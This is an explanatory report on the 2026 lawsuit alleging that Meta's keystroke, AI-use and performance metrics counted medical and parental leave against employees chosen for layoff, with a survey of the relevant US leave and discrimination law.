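# Keystroke and Activity Tracking, Protected Leave and the 2026 Meta Layoffs

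## The dispute and the terms it turns on

In July 2026, 26 employees of Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the company over how it had chosen people for layoffs two months earlier. They argue that software that counts keystrokes, messages or code changes records no activity while someone is on medical or parental leave, so that person's score drops. They allege that these low scores helped put them on the layoff list, and that Meta in effect punished them for taking legally protected leave.

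The 26 workers suing Meta include engineers, managers, researchers and designers. They filed anonymously in the federal court for the Northern District of California. All of them had taken protected leave and had asked for or received a disability accommodation, according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers on medical, parental* (ABC News, 2026). Meta denies the claim, and a spokesperson said that people, not AI, make its workforce decisions. Linh Doan, a human resources director at Meta, told the court in a declaration that business leaders chose whom to dismiss by documented, neutral criteria (Black, *'Wave of the Future'*, 2026). Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to halt the layoffs. On 24 August he said that the workers were unlikely to get a longer-lasting order either (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*,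 2026). The claims now go to private arbitration, one worker at a time, and no court or arbitrator is known to have decided whether Meta broke the law.

Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of its workforce. It had announced the layoffs in April as part of an effort to become "A.I.-first", according to the law firm Manatt's summary of the case, *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. The suit appears to be the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in choosing people for layoff, according to a Reuters report in the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). Two better-known California lawsuits over AI in employment, against the software firms Workday and Eightfold, concern tools that screen job applicants. The Meta workers therefore have little precedent on AI to cite, and they argue mostly from older statutes on leave, disability and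 pregnancy.

### Timeline

- January 2026: Meta introduces Checkpoint, a new performance-review system.
- April: Meta begins its Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which records US employees' keystrokes, mouse activity and some screen content, with the stated purpose of training AI.
- 20 May: Meta sends out the layoff notices and cuts off the affected employees' access to its systems.
- 22 June: Meta pauses the keystroke programme.
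- 13 July: The 26 employees file suit.
- 17 July: Judge Orrick refuses a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that holds things as they are for a short time.
- 22 July: The first separations fall due, with others to follow later in July and in August.
- 10 August: MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026) summarises Meta's argument against a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would hold things as they are until the claims are decided.
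- 24 August: At the injunction hearing, Orrick says the workers are unlikely to win the order. No later written ruling on it is publicly known.

For the nine weeks between 20 May and 22 July, the laid-off workers stayed on the payroll but did no work, so some accounts call the plaintiffs current employees and others call them former employees. The keystroke programme began in April at the earliest and had at most seven weeks of data when the notices went out, which limits what it can explain.

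### The terms

Protected leave is time off that the law forbids an employer to punish, taken for illness, pregnancy, a new child or family care. An approved twelve weeks off after giving birth is typically protected, unlike an extra two weeks of holiday taken without asking. The rules vary by statute and by state. The workers rely on several statutes, including the Family and Medical Leave Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act.

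An activity metric is a number computed from recorded work behaviour, such as the count of code changes an engineer submits in a quarter. It can also be based on keystrokes, messages or the use of AI tools. An employer can measure AI use in tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes. A manager's opinion of the engineer's design work is not an activity metric, although a manager who can see the number may well rely on it when forming that opinion.

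A proxy is a measure that does not name a protected trait but varies with it, so a decision based on the measure depends partly on the trait. For example, if a company ranks employees by the number of messages they send in a year, a woman who works at the same pace as her colleague but spends 12 of the 52 weeks on maternity leave will have a count about 23% below his. She ranks lower even though no one entered her pregnancy as a factor. The count is a loose proxy because it also falls for someone who had a slow spring or prefers to talk in person. A loose proxy can still do harm if enough of the people near the bottom of the ranking are there because of leave. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a law firm's note to employers, treats the suit, which has proved nothing yet, as a reason for companies to check what their neutral metrics measure.

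Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when a director takes an analyst off the promotion list because she is pregnant. One of the Meta plaintiffs alleges similarly deliberate treatment, a claim that need not involve software. He says a manager warned him that he would be selected for the coming layoffs if he took medical leave.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient business justification. For example, a firm might dismiss everyone below a fixed yearly output and lose 20% of its women and 10% of its men. If it cannot show that the job requires that output, the rule has a disparate impact, even if nobody intended harm. The workers' lawyers similarly argue that Meta's process recorded absence as weak performance, and that this falls more heavily on women because they take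 more pregnancy and caregiving leave. The lawyers have to base the argument on sex because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute in which Congress codified the doctrine, covers sex but does not list people who take leave as a protected group.

The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but workers can still sue on their own, as ABC News noted. State law may also help them. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, another law firm's account, cites new California regulations against automated decision systems that have a disparate impact based on disability or sex.

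The strength of Meta's defence depends on which kind of discrimination the workers are trying to prove. If business leaders did apply neutral criteria, that is a good defence against a claim of disparate treatment but a much weaker one against a claim of disparate impact, which can be based on the effects of a neutral criterion. In a disparate impact case, Meta would have to justify the criterion itself.

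In arbitration, an arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. An employee who signs an arbitration agreement and later loses her job usually has to bring her claim alone and in private, instead of joining her colleagues in a class action. Companies say arbitration is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, while critics say it often favours employers. The Meta workers signed such agreements as a condition of their jobs and have started proceedings with the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers these cases.

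Their agreements contain a narrow exception for temporary court orders, and the lawsuit relies on it. The workers want the judge to keep them employed until the arbitrators decide. Companies more often use this kind of exception, against people they accuse of taking trade secrets or poaching clients. Because the exception covers only temporary orders, nothing Judge Orrick says settles who is right. In July he wrote that the workers had raised at least "serious questions going to the merits", a phrase their lawyers repeated in a press release. In August he said the record did not persuade him that they were likely to succeed. Both remarks concern whether to keep things as they are for now, and he made both before anyone had tested the evidence.

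### Three questions that reports often merge

The dispute raises three separate questions: whether Meta collected the data, whether the data fed the selection, and whether the selection unlawfully harmed people on leave. Answering one leaves the other two open, yet coverage of the case often conflates them. A clear example is *Meta Sued for AI-Driven Layoff Discrimination Against Employees on Medical and Parental* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its AI-generated summary begins with the workers' allegations, then states as fact that the AI-driven process failed to account for protected leave. The note explaining the entry's classification treats both the use of AI and the discriminatory result as facts. The entry dates from the day after the workers filed, when the public had their complaint and Meta's short denial.

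The workers' case is strongest on data collection, because Meta did run a programme that recorded keystrokes. They also allege that the scores drew on keystroke monitoring, dashboards of AI token use and Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*. Wiessner's *Analysis-Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* describes a further allegation, of a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. A programme that records keystrokes to train AI does not prove that such a score existed, because a company can collect data for one purpose without using it for another.

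The keystroke programme ran only briefly before the notices. An employee whose leave ended in autumn 2025, for example, was back at work for that whole period, so a gap in the programme's keystroke records cannot explain their selection for layoff. Their case has to rest on a measure that covers the time they were on leave, such as a performance rating or an older activity metric.

The two sides contradict each other most directly on whether any of the data was used to select employees for layoffs. The workers allege in their complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), that Meta built the list with a "constellation" of AI systems rather than the judgment of managers who knew the work. Meta has answered that humans made every decision and has denied choosing whom to lay off based on employees' use of AI.

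The second of those denials helps Meta more than the first. A director who picks names from a spreadsheet sorted by score has made a human decision, but the score has still influenced it. "People, not AI" is therefore compatible with much of what the workers allege. For the core of their claim, it would be enough that the person who selected them gave weight to a score that counted their leave against them.

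So far they have not been able to show that either. Orrick observed that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". He considered himself bound to accept Meta's account because they had no evidence to rebut it, but he did not vouch for it. Black quotes his remark that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, will be necessary in the arbitrations to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses. The workers' lawyers, who say that "Meta holds virtually all the relevant information", have made a public appeal to current and former Meta employees who know how the company used AI in the selection.

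Unlawful harm could occur without any of the software. A manager who marks a colleague down for producing less in a year when she took leave has counted that leave against her, even without keystroke data. Meta could also have used activity scores in the selection without penalizing leave, by computing them only over the weeks each person worked. The workers allege that it did not do this. HR Grapevine (2026) quotes their claim that the company "did not exclude protected-leave time from any throughput metric", meaning any measure of how much a person produces.

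The plaintiffs' own histories cannot show that the layoffs fell disproportionately on people who took leave. All 26 took leave, but they came together to bring a case about leave, and they make up about one in 300 of the people laid off. Testing for a disproportionate effect requires comparing the layoff rate among all employees who had recently taken leave with the rate among comparable colleagues who had not. Meta laid off about one in ten employees overall. If the rate was also one in ten among leave-takers, the claim of a disproportionate effect would be weak, though an individual worker could still prove that leave counted in his or her own case. If it was one in five, Meta would have a large difference to explain. The company has the leave records and layoff list needed to calculate these rates.

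## The rules on counting leave against an employee, as of May 2026

Under the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 (FMLA), a Meta worker can win without company-wide layoff rates by proving that her own leave counted against her. The other federal statutes in the case concern disability, sex and pregnancy, and two of them also let a worker challenge a neutral criterion because of its effect on a group.

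### The Family and Medical Leave Act

The Act applies to employers with 50 or more employees. Under the Labor Department's regulations, set out in eCFR's *The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993*, an employee qualifies after 12 months with the company if she worked at least 1,250 hours (about 24 hours a week) in the year before her leave. The company must also have at least 50 employees within 75 miles of her worksite. An engineer who joined ten months before his child's birth would have to wait another two months to qualify.

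An eligible employee can take up to 12 workweeks off in a 12-month period for a new child, for her own or a close relative's serious health condition, or for certain needs arising from a relative's military deployment. The leave is unpaid unless she has paid leave to use. When she returns, she has a right to the same job or an equivalent one. She can sometimes take the leave in pieces, such as a day a week for chemotherapy. Leave taken this way looks like a run of slow days in activity data and is harder to spot than one long gap.

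The negative-factor rule, section 825.220(c) of the regulations, forbids employers to treat an employee's FMLA leave as a "negative factor" in decisions about her job. eCFR's *Protection for employees who request leave or otherwise assert FMLA rights* contains the full text. The rule lists hiring, promotion and discipline as examples, and appeals courts have also applied it to dismissals and layoffs. Discouraging someone from taking leave is also unlawful, so a manager's threat to lay off an employee who takes it could itself be a violation.

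The rule also forbids employers to count the leave under a "no fault" attendance policy, which typically gives a worker a point for each absence, whatever the reason, and leads to dismissal at a set total. Even though such a policy treats all absences alike, an employer breaks the law by adding points for protected leave. The Meta workers make much the same objection to activity scores, where missing code changes, rather than points, count against a worker.

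The leading decision for California on how to prove a violation is *Bachelder v. America West Airlines* (2001), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the western states. Penny Bachelder supervised several gates at Phoenix airport. She took five weeks of medical leave in 1994, about three months of maternity leave in 1995 and three more weeks off in February 1996. That April she stayed home for a day with a sick baby, and the airline fired her soon afterwards. Her supervisor gave three reasons in the termination letter: 16 absences since mid-January, neglect of an Employee of the Month programme, and poor punctuality.

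America West argued that the February absences were not protected because Bachelder had used up her 12 weeks the year before. The regulations allow four methods of counting the 12-month period, and the airline had never told its employees which one it used. The court therefore applied the method most favourable to her, the calendar year, which gave her a new 12 weeks in January and protected the absences.

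The court held that Bachelder needed to show only that protected leave was more likely than not a negative factor in the decision, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. She could use direct or circumstantial evidence. The court refused to apply the test common in discrimination cases, in which the employer offers a legitimate reason and the worker then tries to show that it is a pretext. Bachelder met the standard even though leave was only one of the three reasons in her letter.

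The airline's honest belief that the absences were unprotected was not a defense either, because good faith affects only the damages. An employer that violates the Act owes lost pay and interest, and the same amount again unless it proves that it acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

In *Bachelder*, America West knew it was counting absences. A director who sees only a ranking may not know that leave lowered someone's place in it, and the case does not settle whether an employer "uses" leave when nobody making the decision is aware of it. The ban on counting leave under no-fault attendance policies helps the workers here, because a points total, like an activity score, does not show why someone was absent.

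In *Bachelder*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the regulation by deferring to the Labor Department under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in June 2024. An employer could now ask a court to interpret the statute without that deference. But the Supreme Court said it was not overturning earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, and in October 2024 the Ninth Circuit (2024) still cited *Bachelder* for the standard of proof.

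Courts elsewhere differ on which test to use. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, has upheld the negative-factor regulation and allowed a worker to win when leave was one of several motives, according to HR Daily Advisor, a human resources publication. Several other circuits use the burden-shifting test that the Ninth Circuit rejected. The difference could matter for the Meta plaintiffs, who live in six states and Washington, D.C., according to Carlton Fields.

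#### The "would have been laid off anyway" defence

Under section 825.216, an employee on leave has no greater right to her job than if she had kept working. Her employer can lay her off during her leave and does not have to take her back, but it must prove that she would have lost the job anyway.

Suppose a company dismisses every engineer who made fewer than 150 code changes in a year. One engineer took 12 weeks of leave and made 120 changes in the other 40 weeks, or three a week. At that pace she would have made 156 in a full year, so she lost her job because of her leave. A colleague took the same leave and made 100 changes, or 2.5 a week. He would have made only 130 in a full year and been dismissed anyway. Assuming that both would have kept up their pace, the company has a defence against his claim but not against hers.

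The colleague's case is less clear-cut in the Ninth Circuit. He could argue that the company counted his leave against him, which is all a worker must prove under *Bachelder*. The company would reply that the Act entitles him to no more than he would have had without the leave.

A narrow exception also applies to "key employees", the best-paid 10% of staff within 75 miles of the worksite, which could include many senior engineers. An employer can refuse to reinstate a key employee if taking her back would cause it "substantial and grievous economic injury". It must give her written notice of her status when she asks for leave or when the leave begins, whichever is earlier.

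### Performance targets not reduced for leave

The clearest statement on targets is in *Pagel v. TIN Inc* (2012), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Jeff Pagel, who sold packaging for TIN, missed work in the summer of 2006 for heart tests, an angioplasty and another hospital stay. In August his manager criticised him for falling sales and too few daily sales calls. He fired Pagel in October, after spending a day watching him visit customers in a city where Pagel had no appointments. Pagel had one day's notice of the visit.

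The court held that the Act does not require an employer to lower its standards for the time an employee is on the job, but it can require an adjustment so that the employee is not penalised for having been away. Pagel said that Kremer's per-day figures included days when Pagel was receiving treatment. If so, Kremer divided by too many days. A daily average can penalise leave if it counts days the employee was away. For example, a salesman who makes 60 calls in 15 days at work averages four a day, but only three if his manager divides by all 20 working days in the month.

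Pagel's employer counted the wrong days, while the employer in the Seventh Circuit's *Lewis v. School District #70* (2008) left the workload unchanged. Debra Lewis, a bookkeeper for an Illinois school district, took intermittent leave to care for her dying mother. The district docked her pay for the days she missed but still expected her to do the whole job, and it hired no part-time help. It then removed her from the post. In a letter, the superintendent gave her only one reason, that she missed "too much work" to do the essential parts of her job.

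The court decided that a jury could find Lewis's leave "illusory", because she was doing a full-time job on part-time pay. If so, her late payments and missing reports would be a result of the leave and would not justify removing her. But Lewis sued for retaliation, and she had unusually good evidence of motive. On a tape of a closed meeting, school board members called the Act's requirements "ludicrous" and encouraged the superintendent to document Lewis's mistakes. A worker whose only evidence is a low score would find it harder to prove retaliation.

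The Seventh Circuit addressed the problem again in *Wayland v. OSF Healthcare System* (2024). The plaintiff managed at least 30 people and took one or two days of leave a week during a major expansion, according to *Performance Expectations May Need to be Adjusted During FMLA* by Goodman, Larson and Chang. Her employer later fired her for failing to meet an improvement plan. SHRM, a human resources association, reports that the appeals court found a genuine dispute in her case.

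The Ninth Circuit's *Xin Liu v. Amway Corporation* (2003), which binds federal trial courts in California, has the facts closest to the Meta case. Liu, a scientist, was on maternity leave when Amway decided to cut at least one position in her department. Her supervisor, Kha Tran, had repeatedly refused to extend her leave and complained about doing her work. He gave her an overall score of 2.52, a 19% drop from her evaluation six months earlier and the lowest in the department. Another manager, who had the main responsibility for choosing whom to dismiss, relied on the scores and on supervisors' recommendations and chose Liu.

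The court held that a jury could conclude that Tran had counted the leave against Liu in her score and his recommendation. It made no difference that someone else had the main say in the dismissal. This helps the Meta workers, because even a fair-minded director can still act on a score that penalises leave. But the court also treated the subjectivity of Liu's score as a reason for suspicion, since it was one man's opinion and gave her the lowest possible marks for vague "soft skills". A worker scored on a count of code changes could not make that argument, so the case would help her less. She would have to challenge how the employer calculated the count.

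A sudden drop in an employee's appraisal scores can also be evidence of interference with leave under the Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA). *Inconsistent performance appraisal scores may support FMLA interference claim* (Danaher, 2010) describes *Cutcher v. Kmart*, an unpublished Sixth Circuit decision. A woman who had requested leave scored far lower in a layoff appraisal than in her annual review 20 days earlier, and the court thought this might support a jury verdict in her favour.

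Employers win some of these cases. SHRM describes a railroad that cut six of its 16 operations supervisors in 2016, including one who was on leave. Its human resources team had compared the supervisors on a spreadsheet that included three years of performance ratings, efficiency test scores, and discipline and attendance records. An appeals court upheld judgment for the railroad. A long record of ratings helps an employer show that it would have made the same choice if the employee had not taken leave, particularly if much of the record predates the leave.

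Apart from *Bachelder*, the decisions in workers' favor established only that a jury should hear the case. Employers still have a good deal of freedom. They can dismiss someone who performs badly during the weeks she works, and they do not have to credit her with work she never did. A leave-neutral score, which protected leave neither lowers nor raises, would respect both limits.

Employers have more freedom with bonuses. Under section 825.215(c)(2), a company can deny a bonus tied to a goal such as hours worked, products sold or perfect attendance if the employee missed the goal because of FMLA leave. It must treat other kinds of leave the same way, so if a colleague on paid holiday would still get the bonus, an employee who used paid holiday for an FMLA purpose must get it too. An annual output figure can therefore be a lawful reason to withhold a bonus from someone who was on leave but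 an unlawful reason to dismiss her. A company that reuses a bonus score for layoffs could easily miss this difference.

### Disability, sex and pregnancy

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to employers with 15 or more employees and protects workers as soon as they start the job. An employer may not treat a qualified worker worse because of a disability, and it must make reasonable accommodations unless they would cause undue hardship. Leave can be an accommodation, even for someone who has used up her 12 weeks under the FMLA. Courts disagree about how much leave an employer must allow. The Seventh Circuit decided in 2017 that employers might have to allow a few more days or weeks but not long-term medical leave, according to the law firm Taft's *Caught between the FMLA and the ADA*.

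The ADA also prohibits selection criteria that screen out or tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the employer shows that the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. This rule can protect an employee who took no leave. For example, a programmer who dictates her code because of a hand injury will have a low keystroke count even if she works every day.

Federal guidance from 2002 addresses a situation close to the present dispute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment discrimination laws, described a company that compares its salespeople's results over a year and dismisses anyone more than 25% below the median. One salesperson falls below that threshold after taking five months of leave as an accommodation, and the company dismisses her without prorating her results. In the EEOC's view, the company retaliated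 against her and denied her the accommodation. Courts do not have to follow the guidance, but its reasoning applies to code changes as easily as to sales.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination because of sex, and the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 extended that to pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions. An employer must treat women affected by pregnancy like other employees who are similar in their ability or inability to work. An employer that lowers the yearly target of a man who spent two months recovering from surgery would struggle to justify not doing the same for a woman who spent two months recovering from childbirth.

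To bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, a worker must identify the particular employment practice that disproportionately harms one sex. Even if the employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, she can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that it refuses to adopt. She would presumably propose calculating the same metric only over the weeks each employee worked, which would be little burden on an employer.

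The requirement to identify a particular practice could be a problem for workers who do not know how their employer chose them for layoff. Congress partly addressed this by letting a worker challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if she can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That could help the Meta plaintiffs, who describe many overlapping systems.

The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since June 2023, requires employers with 15 or more employees to accommodate limitations related to pregnancy and childbirth, even if they are not disabilities. An employer may not force a woman to take leave if another reasonable accommodation would let her keep working, and it may not punish her for requesting or using an accommodation. A woman who was given time off for prenatal appointments and then lost her job because of the missed hours could sue under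 the Act, no matter how briefly she had worked there.

| Law | Does it provide for a disparate-impact claim? | What else a worker can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Family and Medical Leave Act | No | Protected leave was a negative factor, or the employer interfered with the leave in another way |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Yes | Worse treatment because of disability, or refusal of a reasonable accommodation |
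| Title VII with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act | Yes, based on sex | Worse treatment because of sex or pregnancy |
| Pregnant Workers Fairness Act | No | Refusal of a reasonable accommodation, or punishment for requesting or using one |

### California and New York City

California gives some new parents more time off than federal law does. The Ninth Circuit explained in Liu's case that a woman disabled by pregnancy can take up to four months of leave and then another 12 weeks to care for the baby. Taking both in full would leave a gap of about 29 weeks in her activity data.

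California's rules on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025, about eight months before Meta's layoff notices. They interpret the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main employment discrimination law, and apply to employers with five or more employees, at least one of them in California, according to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*. The Act covers dismissal as well as hiring.

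California's rules define an automated decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit (quoted in Data Protection Report, *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements*, 2025). The process need not involve AI. Because the definition includes tools that only help people decide, Meta could not avoid the rules just by showing that people made the final selections.

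It might have a better argument if those people worked from an ordinary spreadsheet. Ward's (2025) *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*, written for the California Chamber of Commerce, lists spreadsheets and databases among the exclusions. But the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the ban on discrimination also covers "selection criteria", including any "proxy". A discriminatory criterion in a spreadsheet would still be unlawful. The regulators define a proxy as something closely correlated with a protected characteristic, so the workers may have to show more than a loose connection between a low activity count and sex or disability.

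The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) summarises the main duties. Employers must not use an automated-decision system that harms people because of a protected characteristic, and they must keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years. The law firm Proskauer says this data includes information about individual employees and the outcomes of decisions. If Meta did use an automated-decision system on its California staff, it should still have the scores.

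Lawyers disagree about whether employers must test their systems for bias. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues write in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* that the rules require it. The Council's summary does not mention such a duty. The better reading is in Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025), which treats bias testing as evidence that can support a claim or a defence. A recent, thorough test helps an employer, particularly if it acted on the results, while a worker can use the lack of one against it. The pressure to test is still strong, as the title of Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* suggests.

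The Council dropped a definition of "adverse impact" that was in its 2024 draft. This probably changes little, because California courts already recognised disparate-impact claims under the Act. The final rules also cover both direct discrimination and disparate impact, according to Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025).

New York City's Local Law 144 offers much less to someone who has lost a job. Carlton Fields cites it as requiring a bias audit when an employer uses AI for an automated employment decision, but the city defines an employment decision as screening candidates for employment or employees for promotion, which excludes layoffs. The audits also compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not reveal a penalty for disability or for leave as such. A company that used the same score to decide promotions in the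 city might need an audit for that use, but not having one would not make a layoff unlawful under this law.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

Federal agencies now give disparate-impact cases low priority under an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone.

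The order did not change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress can remove it. A worker must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII or the ADA. If the agency closes the file, it issues a notice of her right to sue, and she then has 90 days to do so. But she loses an investigation by an agency that can demand her employer's records.

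The order has much less effect on claims about leave itself. A worker who argues that her employer used her leave as a negative factor is not making a disparate-impact claim, and she can sue under the FMLA without first going to an agency. The order also does not bind California, whose Civil Rights Department can still investigate disparate impact under state law.

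## What Meta measured about its staff, 2025 to June 2026

More than a year before Meta began to record keystrokes, employees were complaining that its performance ratings penalised leave. In between, Meta replaced its review system, made AI use part of each review and launched the Model Capability Initiative. Some of what the public knows about these systems comes from Meta's statements, much more comes from leaked memos, and some rests on the laid-off workers' complaint.

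### The February 2025 cuts

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in a memo that he had decided to "raise the bar on performance management". Meta planned to dismiss roughly 5% of its about 72,000 employees, or 3,600 people, and refill their roles that year, according to Fortune's *Meta to cut roughly 5% of staff, targeting lowest performers* (2025). The dismissal emails to US staff went out at 5 a.m. Pacific time on 10 February.

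Meta laid off people with low scores in their performance reviews. Shibu reported in *'Creating Fear'* (2025) that managers had to put 12% to 15% of their team in the lower ratings, and that some had to move people down to reach that share. On a team of 20, that is two or three people, even if everyone has done good work. Peter Cappelli, a professor of management at Wharton, told Nolan for *Meta's 'low performer' layoffs disputed by fired staffers and criticized by experts* (2025) that an employee with an acceptable appraisal could still be the lowest performer in a group where everyone was adequate. A quota like this does not refer to leave, but a manager who needs a third name may choose a colleague who was away for four months and completed less work that year.

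Reports that Meta had cut people who took leave appeared within days. *Laid-off Meta employees blast Zuckerberg* (Berger, 2025) collected posts from Blind, an app where verified employees post anonymously. One person who had exceeded expectations for several years "had a baby in 2024, got laid off". Another wrote of "dozens of people with pristine history" who had taken parental or medical leave and lost their jobs. A third had spent six months on maternity leave, and a fourth claimed some people had received the lowest ratings while on medical leave.

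The posts show that people who had recently taken leave lost their jobs, but they cannot show that leave was the reason. Suppose that one Meta employee in 20 took parental or medical leave in 2024. A cut of 3,600 people made without regard to leave would have included about 180 of them, so "dozens" of cases could easily have occurred by chance.

Meta's reply did not address leave. PR Daily's *The Scoop* reports that the company denied the allegations, and quotes the opening of a statement that Meta also sent to other outlets. Business Insider printed a fuller version, in which a spokesperson said that a history of good ratings "does not mean they continue to consistently meet the bar". This addresses the complaints of people who cited their earlier ratings, but it does not explain why the later ratings fell, which is what the people who had been on leave were asking. Meta did not respond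 when Nolan asked how it had identified low performers.

The most informative account came from Elana Reman Safner, a former product counsel who used her own name and had lost her job shortly after returning from maternity leave. According to People Matters, a human resources publication, she wrote that she found it hard to believe she had not done enough "despite Meta indicating my expectations are prorated". If she is right, Meta already had a policy of reducing employees' targets to account for leave. That would help the company by suggesting that it intended to treat leave fairly, but it would also mean Meta knew that an unadjusted target was a problem.

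A prorated target does not solve the problem if managers then rank people by their unadjusted totals. An employee who was away for three months of the year might have a target of nine projects when her colleagues have a target of 12. Even if she meets her target, she may be named one of the two weakest members of the team if her manager has to name two and compares totals. It is unknown whether Meta's managers compared people this way in early 2025, or whether Meta still prorated expectations in 2026.

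The 2025 complaints concerned ratings that managers gave. None of the posts that Berger quotes mentions keystrokes, token counts or software of any kind. If leave lowered those ratings, it did so through managers' judgment. Thomas Roulet, an organisational sociologist at Cambridge, told Nolan that low performance was "a seemingly objective criterion while being entirely subjective". An employer might reasonably want to replace such a label with something it can count, but a count of someone's activity also falls when they are absent.

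### Checkpoint

In January 2026, Meta announced Checkpoint, the replacement for its old reviews. Checkpoint sorts employees into four groups and ties each group to a multiple of the employee's base bonus. *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) summarises these details from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. The last column below applies the multiples to a base bonus of $30,000.

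| Rating | Expected share of staff | Multiple of base bonus | Bonus on a $30,000 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | About 20% | 200% | $60,000 |
| Excellent | About 70% | 115% | $34,500 |
| Needs Improvement | About 7% | Up to 50% | Up to $15,000 |
| Not Meeting Expectations | About 3% | None | $0 |

A few top performers can get up to 300%. The large majority of employees are rated "Excellent", and in this example the next group down gets at least $19,500 less. An employee who drops into that lower group, for instance because nobody adjusted for her leave, loses a lot of money even if she keeps her job.

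The expected share in the two lower groups is 10%, less than the 12% to 15% that managers had to identify a year earlier. Angelo describes the shares as a predicted distribution, which is less strict than a quota. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a director whose department differs from the prediction will probably have to explain why.

Checkpoint has two review cycles a year, each with the same rating scale and a bonus payment. This makes leave more conspicuous than it would be in an annual review, because 12 weeks is 23% of a year but 46% of a half-year. An employee who takes all 12 weeks in one cycle has little more than half the usual time to produce work for that review. Her next review is unaffected, but an annual rating would have combined the two halves. The risk to her is greatest if someone looks only at her most recent rating and it covers the leave.

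The phrase "output over effort" comes from the headline of Angelo's article. A Meta spokesperson said more mildly that the company was "placing greater emphasis on rewarding outstanding performance" and that the new system allowed more frequent feedback, and described Meta's culture as "impact-based". Total output, unlike effort, drops when someone is on leave, and it is unclear from public accounts of Checkpoint whether Meta told its reviewers to adjust for that.

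According to Finet, in *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias*, the laid-off workers allege a more mechanical system, in which Checkpoint's primary metric was how far an employee had adopted AI. They also say that many employees' scores fell sharply after they returned from protected leave or holiday. Angelo, who describes the leaked documents in some detail, mentions no such metric. Other reporting supports a weaker claim, that AI use is one of the things a reviewer considers.

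If scores did fall after an ordinary two-week holiday, the system was probably reacting to absence in general and was not designed to single out medical or parental leave. That would make deliberate discrimination less likely, but it would not excuse the employer for counting legally protected leave against staff, just as a no-fault attendance policy would not.

### AI use in performance reviews

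Meta told its employees in 2025 that AI would soon count in their reviews. Janelle Gale, the company's chief people officer, said that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). She explained in an internal message that Meta wanted to "recognize people who are helping us get there faster", referring to what she called an AI-native future.

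eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) describes what followed. During 2025 employees began to document their AI-driven impact, and in 2026 it became a formal part of evaluations, with an influence on promotions and bonuses. Managers have guidelines for judging how effectively someone uses Meta's internal AI tools. For engineers, this includes whether they use the tools to develop software faster and improve the quality of their code. eWeek relays much of this from other outlets, which in turn rely on unnamed sources and internal documents, so the details are less certain than Gale's own words.

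It matters whether Meta measured the impact of its employees' AI use or the amount. Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant a few well-chosen questions and finishes a difficult job in two weeks instead of six, while a colleague leaves an AI agent running all night and throws away what it produces. The colleague used AI more, but the engineer's use had more impact. Gale's phrase points to impact, which a manager has to judge. But the workers allege that Zuckerberg told staff reviews would consider how much they used AI, as Finet reports, and a computer can count that.

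Meta seemed to want staff to use AI for its own sake. It was urging them to work with AI agents even when this slowed them down in the short term, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Allwork.Space as *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). Internal surveys had found that a significant share of engineers did not use the tools consistently, and eWeek presents linking AI use to reviews as a remedy. The company also offered training and an internal game called "Level Up", in which employees earned badges for reaching AI milestones.

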